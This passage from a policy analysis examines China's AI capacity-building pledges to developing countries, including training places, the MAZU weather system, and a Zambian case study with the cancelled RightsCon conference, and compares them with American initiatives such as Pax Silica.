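- AI application centres with six groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC);
- help for 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI.

The training pledge works out at 1,000 places a year. If every course were the size of April's in Shanghai, China would need about 48 a year, or nearly one a week. With groups of 50, the size of the Uzbek teachers' group, it would need 20. Either would be a large increase on the three workshops and nearly 200 people that Fu counted up to May 2026. The pledge is still modest for the recipients, since 1,000 places shared among roughly 130 developing countries would give each fewer than eight a year.

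China has not set a length for the courses, which affects the total amount of training as much as the number of places does. Training 5,000 people would provide 30,000 days of training if each course lasted six days, and 75,000 if each lasted 15.

It is also unclear what counts towards the 5,000. Mao presented the Peking University workshop as an immediate step towards that target. The organisers of the Uzbek course also said they were responding to the pledge, although their course grew out of a partnership between two universities. If China counts all such training, it could reach 5,000 partly by relabelling courses that would have taken place anyway.

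The MAZU pledge has a similar problem with its starting point. Yao reports that by April 2026 the China Meteorological Administration had deployed the system in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, while more than 40 countries were using it through the cloud. If the pledge means full deployment, China has 23 countries to go, but if cloud use is enough, it had passed the target before Xi announced it. The Chinese wording refers to putting the system into use on the ground, which suggests full deployment.

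In at least one recent delivery, China handed over a new version of MAZU to Djibouti during the July conference, according to Xinhua. *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (王, 2026) describes a dock worker there who now gets storm warnings 24 hours ahead by text message and on electronic boards. This service is a more tangible result than most on the Chinese list. Figures on how accurate the warnings are, or on losses avoided, would show how good it is.

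The Shanghai Cooperation Organization centre, one of the six, exists in some form, since it has a director. *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026) reported that the director, Pan Jingyu, spoke at the forum. Planning for the centre had begun before July, so not all of the pledge was new.

On the day of Xi's speech, China's National Development and Reform Commission, its planning body, and other departments issued a similarly named AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, covering data, computing power, open-source sharing, applications, talent, standards, safety governance and AI for the common good. The commission proposes "trustworthy" data spaces where selected industries could exchange data across borders, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for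 AI cooperation, development* (2026). This makes the 2024 plan's goal of cross-border data flows somewhat more concrete, since that plan included no action to match it. The commission also wants wider access to computing services, and Pan Helin, an expert adviser to the industry ministry, called computing for developing countries a key focus. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times reports an amount of computing power, a price or a deadline.

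Alongside the plan, the commission published ten success stories from Chinese AI cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years. The stories were chosen as successes, so they cannot show how often projects succeed.

### Infrastructure, models, data and safety

Yao's report for the Fudan center has the longest list of activities other than training. Yao is the center's secretary-general and also lectured on the April course, so the report is not independent. It is useful mainly because it lists specific projects that others could check.

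Most of the infrastructure on the list is commercial. Tencent announced more than $150 million of investment in Saudi Arabia, including a new cloud region, and Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai. In Cambodia, the company ByteDC launched a cloud service for government departments and banks on Huawei technology. These projects add computing capacity, but the companies expect paying customers, so the projects are not aid, and Saudi Arabia and Dubai are not where capacity is scarcest. Yao also does not show that the Action Plan led to any of these projects.

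Laos is a better example of what the plan offers, because the work there covers infrastructure, models and data in a poor country whose language large developers have little commercial reason to serve. China and Laos are working on computing infrastructure and a Lao-language model through a joint centre, and the national model, LaoAI, was ready for public release in September 2025. China Agricultural University and a Brazilian research institute have also set up a joint laboratory on AI and machinery for family farms in Brazil's dry northeast.

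Open models have probably spread AI capability further than any of the Chinese government's projects. By February 2026 Alibaba had released more than 400 models in its Qwen series, and developers had made over 200,000 derivatives. A team in Uganda used one of the models to build Sunflower, which handles 31 Ugandan languages. The team did the adaptation itself, which is about as close to AI capacity as anything in the record. Singapore's national AI programme also switched from an American model to Qwen as the base for its Southeast Asian model. However, the credit belongs mostly to Alibaba and the Ugandan team, and countries can get the model weights without the Action Plan.

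Data has received less attention. Apart from the Lao material, Yao mentions a test set for how well models handle Lao, and says that MAZU supplies more than 100 kinds of weather data products to 153 countries and regions. Both are useful, but they fall far short of the global data-sharing platform that China proposed exploring in 2024.

Less has been delivered on safety than on the other four goals. China and Southeast Asian ministers agreed to promote an AI safety network that would assess algorithms, warn of risks from models, detect deepfakes and coordinate emergency responses. The network would meet a real need if it goes ahead, but the ministers have agreed only to promote it.

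The courses do little to fill the gap. The Shanghai course in April had two lectures under the heading "AI safety and governance", one on the use of AI in public administration and the other on information management. Neither title suggests that the lecture taught how to test a model before deployment, though China had offered to share its testing practice. Another lecturer did discuss how China balances development with security.

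Regulation gets more attention. In the United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, Li Junhua, head of the UN's economic and social department, told participants in Zhejiang that very few countries had rules for the ethical use of AI in public administration. Li wanted the workshop to connect governance with practice. A regulator from a country with no AI law might well learn something useful there, but checking whether a system obeys a rule takes different skills from writing one.

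### Evidence of lasting skills

The 50 Uzbek teachers who spent a week in Guangzhou learned to produce documents and slides with AI. Most spoke no English and followed the lessons through an interpreter. They also made posters about Chinese-Uzbek friendship, tried calligraphy and visited a car maker's technology museum. This was sensible AI literacy training for a one-week course, since teachers can use the slide-making in their classrooms, but it will not produce people who can adapt a model to Uzbek. Kurshidjon Khudoyberdiev, a lecturer at the partner university, expected the teachers to pass on what they had learned to young people at home. A survey of their schools next year could test this.

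Larger figures need more care. Digital Watch's *China expands AI education strategy through global learning platform* (2026) reports that a Chinese education platform, now with more AI resources, is accessible in around 220 countries and regions. A website can be accessible nearly everywhere without many people finishing a lesson. Huawei's agreement to train 20,000 young Peruvians, which Yao lists, covers four times as many people as Xi's five-year pledge to the whole developing world, but the number who complete the training could be quite different. A smaller programme in Colombia has got further, and Chinese institutions have helped to train a first group of 125 teachers there.

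None of the accounts of the workshops cites an outside evaluation, a test of what participants learned or a follow-up after they went home. Yao concedes that the effectiveness of some projects "will need to be tested through continued operation". The same report, from a sympathetic Chinese institution, argues that effective cooperation should go beyond equipment purchases, access to platforms and "short-term training".

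Nearly all the participants quoted are enthusiastic. John Nusu Nwamanzi, a Kenyan official at the Tsinghua workshop, hoped to take back ideas on AI research and applications. Dmitry Barovik, a Belarusian mathematician at the October workshop in Shanghai, was impressed that big Chinese companies could build large language models from scratch. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but they were guests speaking to Chinese media or officials while the workshops were still going on. Complaining would have been awkward, and it was too early to know what would prove useful.

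Saleh, the Egyptian official, may best illustrate how the workshops are useful. He works on innovation and digital affairs at Egypt's foreign ministry and had already visited China in May 2025, the month of the Tsinghua workshop. He told the Shanghai Municipal Government that on this trip he wanted to strengthen AI cooperation between Egypt and China. Meeting people during a week-long workshop can help with that, even if no participant learns to train a model.

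## What China seeks and how others judge it

Chinese officials present AI capacity-building as a matter of fairness between states. When a reporter asked about the Progress Report on 26 October 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that global governance could not become "more just and equitable" unless the Global South as a whole gained capacity. He wanted developing countries to have more "representation and voice" and said that China respects every country's "digital sovereignty", according to Xinhua.

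China has included its other stated aims in joint texts with its partners. At their 2025 summit in Tianjin, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a bloc that includes Russia and India, affirmed that "all countries have equal rights to develop and use artificial intelligence", according to Lingua Sinica. A year earlier, at a summit in Beijing, China and African governments agreed that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

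Digital sovereignty is the vaguest of these terms. Broadly, it means a government's authority over the data, networks and technology in its territory. A small country might invoke it to keep health records off foreign servers, or a government might invoke it to reject foreign objections to how it treats critics online. Lingua Sinica, published by the China Media Project, leans towards the second reading, arguing that when Chinese officials write of "respecting national sovereignty" in AI, they usually mean rules centred on the state rather than on citizens.

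African officials often have the first meaning in mind. In Xinhua's *AI partnership with China creates opportunities for Africa's socioeconomic dev't* (2026), Robert Lisinge of the UN Economic Commission for Africa called technological sovereignty a primary concern. He said that Africa stores only 2% of its data locally and asked partners to help build data centres there. China and an African government can therefore endorse the same statement about sovereignty for different reasons.

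China supports the UN, but it also wants "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the American think tank Brookings. The phrase refers to the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The two positions are compatible on paper, since the new organisation's members are supposed to promote convergence with the UN's work. They would no longer be compatible if China took its proposals for rules to Shanghai first.

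### Diplomatic support at the UN

If China were using AI assistance to win diplomatic support, recipients would endorse its texts, and some would take positions they otherwise would not. Recipients have endorsed its texts. African governments welcomed the Global AI Governance Initiative at the 2024 Beijing summit, and dozens of countries have signed the agreement for the Shanghai organisation.

It is much harder to show that governments have changed their positions, because China is offering something they already want. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Even the United States supported China's resolution in 2024. A better test would compare recipients'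 votes on subjects that matter to Beijing, such as its human rights record, before and after they received help. Without that comparison, the claim that China gains support at the UN in return for its help rests mostly on shared wording.

### Markets for models and equipment

The commercial aim is easier to document because Chinese leaders state it openly. On a visit to Lusaka in November 2025, Premier Li Qiang named AI, mining and electric vehicles as sectors where China wanted more business with Zambia, according to Xinhua's *China ready to explore industrial cooperation potential with Zambia, says Chinese premier* (2025).

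If training helps to open markets, one would expect Chinese vendors to train the governments that buy from them, as Huawei is doing in Zambia. In May 2026 Huawei signed a memorandum with the Smart Zambia Institute, the government's digital services agency, on AI-powered services across all 25 ministries. It includes training for 5,000 Zambian technology professionals by 2028, the same number of places as in Xi's five-year pledge. Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026) describes a course for Zambian officials on language models, AI data centres and AI agents, which Huawei began in November.

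But Huawei opened an office in Zambia in 2004, two decades before Wang's speech, so it did not need the Action Plan to enter the country. Training with a commercial motive can also still be valuable. A company that sells a data centre has good reason to teach people to run it, although it will teach them on its own products.

The market explanation works less well for open-weight models, since a developer earns nothing directly when a government downloads one. Some users may later pay for Chinese cloud services, but others will run the model on their own machines.

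### Influence over standards

The evidence on China's influence over standards clearly shows that it is proposing them in international bodies, but not that others are adopting them. The members of the Shanghai organisation are to align technical standards. In July 2026, a Chinese government research institute used a UN telecoms summit in Geneva to launch an initiative on evaluating large AI models, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and resources. The choice of tests helps determine which models count as accurate or safe.

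There is no clear case yet of a developing country adopting a Chinese AI standard because of the Action Plan or the Group of Friends. But countries can also adopt standards along with the equipment they install. Li (2026), in *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects*, finds that nearly two decades of Chinese-built networks have left Zambia highly dependent on Chinese standards, firms and experts. Li, a researcher at a German development institute, interviewed officials and industry professionals in Lusaka between 2017 and 2023.

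China's defenders can fairly reply that every large technology power promotes its standards, and that a country with no tests of its own might welcome a shared set. That country would be in a less comfortable position if China and the United States split over standards for AI agents, which participants in a Brookings dialogue in July 2026 thought might happen.

### A counter to American controls and alliances

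Just Security, an American law and policy journal, links China's image as a champion of multilateralism to its "direct opposition to U.S. export controls". Its analysis concerns a separate document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, but Fu's use of the 2024 resolution against an American investment rule supports the same reading. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* goes further, describing AI as "geopolitical infrastructure" for China, like the Belt and Road.

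Developing countries could also lose access to chips, so opposing the controls may serve their interests too. The language alone therefore does not show that China is using these countries.

China has gained a platform from which to criticise American policy, but some of its partners have also joined an American alliance, which suggests that China is not succeeding in building a bloc as a counterweight. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, in June 2026, and signed the agreement for China's organisation the following month. Costa Rica, whose ambassador spoke at a Group of Friends event in 2025, joined Pax Silica at the same summit as Kazakhstan.

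### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Zambia also provides the most detailed evidence for the objection that Chinese help creates dependence. Chinese lenders committed about $962 million to ten digital projects there between 2000 and 2024, according to Boston University data that Li cites. They committed about 77% of that while Edgar Lungu was president, from 2015 to 2021.

Huawei was the main contractor for the largest programme, Smart Zambia. The government brought in its procurement authority only after signing the contract. Some officials thought Huawei's prices were inflated and pointed to an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, or about $200 each. They did not formally object, because the president wanted the project.

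Later events in Zambia support the reply that recipients can bargain. President Hakainde Hichilema's government cancelled the undisbursed part of Smart Zambia's second phase in 2022. The next year, Zambian officials travelled to Beijing to renegotiate a digital television project and asked for relief on about $13 million of debt. The Chinese company, StarTimes, agreed to consider the request. Li concludes that Zambian officials have real influence, but mainly when their advice suits the president's priorities. The new government also replaced many of the people who knew the old contracts, which made the projects harder to oversee. Li therefore recommends protecting technical posts in procurement and contract monitoring from political turnover. This would also be a form of AI capacity-building.

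The other common reply is that governments can run open-weight models locally. This reduces their dependence on the model's maker but not on the suppliers of chips, cloud services and maintenance. The supply of open models is also not guaranteed. Participants in the Brookings dialogue saw Chinese developers moving, under commercial pressure, towards a mixture of open and staged releases.

### Surveillance, censorship and money

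Critics also fear that Chinese technology spreads surveillance. Li cites Willem Gravett's 2022 article *Digital Neocolonialism: The Chinese Surveillance State in Africa*. The Smart Zambia programme included surveillance equipment, but its deployment had stalled by 2019–2020 and never went beyond limited pilot zones.

This is only partly reassuring, because officials objected to the cost, the debt and the weak procurement rather than to surveillance itself, so a cheaper system might have gone ahead. But the published accounts of the Action Plan's workshops describe no training in surveillance, so concern about surveillance applies more to what Chinese companies sell than to what the workshops teach.

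There is less evidence on censorship in AI training. Lingua Sinica describes a forum in Luoyang in May 2025 where Chinese and Southeast Asian officials and media professionals discussed AI, "fake news" and media governance. Such talks could spread censorship practices or simply cover deepfakes. The forum was also separate from the Action Plan.

Some anonymous participants in the Brookings dialogue complained instead that China's diplomacy has little substance. Tanner and colleagues summarise their view of the World AI Cooperation Organization as "more of an optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. The participants also thought it had few African members, although about a third of its first signatories were African. Their criticism is stronger on money, since no budget has been announced. One reply from the same discussion is that China's open models have done more than its diplomatic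 commitments.

### "Friendship" and a cancelled conference

Lingua Sinica objects to the Group's name on political grounds, writing that "friendship" in the Chinese Communist Party's diplomacy generally carries "political expectations of accommodation of China's core interests". The name alone is weak evidence of such expectations, because "Group of Friends" is a standard name at the UN. But a dispute in Zambia in the spring of 2026 offers a partial test of the claim.

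RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, was due to open in Lusaka on 5 May. On 27 April Zambia's technology ministry told the organiser, Access Now, that Chinese diplomats objected to the Taiwanese participants. Access Now says it then learned from several informal sources that the government would let the event proceed only if the organiser moderated certain topics and excluded Taiwanese participants, even online. Access Now refused and cancelled the conference on 29 April, Lingua Sinica reports.

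The Zambian government gave other reasons, saying it needed "comprehensive disclosure" about the conference's themes, and the technology minister mentioned pending security clearances for some speakers. Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026) called these reasons "flimsy". According to Tech Policy Press' *RightsCon canceled after Zambia requires full alignment with national values*, the Zambian site News Diggers! cited unnamed sources who said the problem was that Taiwanese delegates might criticise China at a venue the Chinese government had donated. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and nobody answered the phone at the Zambian embassy there (Satter, 2026).

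Access Now's account is specific, and it received the ministry's message directly, but the alleged conditions are less certain because it heard of them through intermediaries. If the account is right, Zambia met the kind of expectation Lingua Sinica describes by accommodating China on Taiwan. Chinese diplomats would also have pressed another government about who could speak at a technology conference in its capital, which would be difficult to reconcile with China's respect for digital sovereignty.

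This does not show that AI cooperation gave China its leverage. China was also central to Zambia's debt restructuring, which probably matters more to Zambia's government than any workshop. Still, the timing was awkward. On 5 May, when RightsCon was due to open, Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, was in New York co-chairing the Group of Friends with China. He argued there that developing countries should base their use of AI on national priorities, according to the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN's *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026).

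### Zambia's conditions

That August, Zambia and China opened talks on deeper AI cooperation in infrastructure, skills and locally tailored applications, and Zambian officials attached conditions (Whitehead, 2026, *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China*). The government's chief technology officer, Kasali Musenge, had set out similar requirements in May, at the event where Huawei signed its memorandum. Every AI system in government must fit the national digital architecture, safeguard data sovereignty and be secure by design. Musenge also called dependence on outside technical expertise "a form of digital sovereignty risk", according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026).

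Zambia gave that warning while signing an agreement with Huawei that it hopes will reduce the risk. Vice-President Mutale Nalumango said the two sides would invest together in a national data centre so that critical data could stay in the country, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*. ITWeb Africa mentions only a joint feasibility study, so construction may be some way off.

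A data centre in Lusaka would keep the data in Zambia, but control over it would depend on who holds the administrator accounts, who installs the updates and whether Zambia could move its systems to another supplier. Musenge's requirements would have little force unless Zambia's contracts covered those points.

The conditions have not slowed cooperation. Chinese representatives at a seminar with Zambian officials proposed adapting AI to local needs and introducing university courses, according to Zambia Monitor's *China reaffirms support for Zambia’s digital transformation*. In October Mulungushi University opened what Xinhua's *AI-focused Confucius Institute to advance Zambia-China cooperation* (2026) calls Africa's first AI-focused Confucius Institute. Confucius Institutes are Chinese-backed centres better known for teaching language and culture. Huawei's course for officials followed a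 week after the opening.

Zambia has other partners. The World Bank is lending it $100 million for its digital programme, and India offers it 170 training places a year in more than 300 fields, including AI, according to TechAfrica News (2026). Zambia's foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, also said publicly that the government had rejected parts of a proposed $2 billion health agreement with the United States that involved sharing citizens' data and favouring American mining companies, as reported in Mining Focus Africa's *Zambia Rejects US Conditions Tied to Health and Critical Minerals Negotiations*. On this record, Zambia bargains with both China and the United States over money and data. If Access Now is right about RightsCon, Zambia had much less room to bargain over Taiwan.

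### Other partner governments

South Africa, which also signed the Shanghai agreement, sent its science minister, Blade Nzimande, and a delegation of scientists and officials to Shanghai in September 2026, where the country was guest of honour at an innovation forum. Around the same time, a Chinese research official, Li Xiuquan, promoted open-source technology and shared data sets as ways to make AI more accessible to developing countries, according to SAnews' *China seeks deeper AI cooperation with Global South* (2026).

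Cameroon's minister Minette Libom Li Likeng praised China's open approach to cooperation and said that AI governance should leave no country marginalised, Fudan University reports. Her praise seems sincere, but a guest or a new signatory would be expected to offer it. Kazakhstan's decision to join both the Chinese and the American initiatives is more informative because it shows a government avoiding a choice between them.

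### What the United States offered

The American offer is more openly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to allies and partners. Pax Silica followed that December and had 24 signatories by the end of its June 2026 summit. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement on AI and economic growth. The State Department then invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot to speed technology shipments through Panama's ports.

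Neither power has put much public money behind these initiatives. Participants in the Brookings dialogue criticised Pax Silica's funding as small for its ambitions and noted that it had no public roadmap. China offers training more broadly, to developing countries in general. American companies have the strongest models, but buyers cannot be sure of keeping access to them. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and that some firms are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable.

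American policy towards the UN has hardened since 2024. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. It attended the UN's global dialogue that July only at working level, and its representative, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption and economic growth.

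The Biden administration was also wary of a central UN role, but it negotiated over the wording of China's resolution. The United States has since taken less part in such negotiations, which has made it easier for China to speak for developing countries at the UN.
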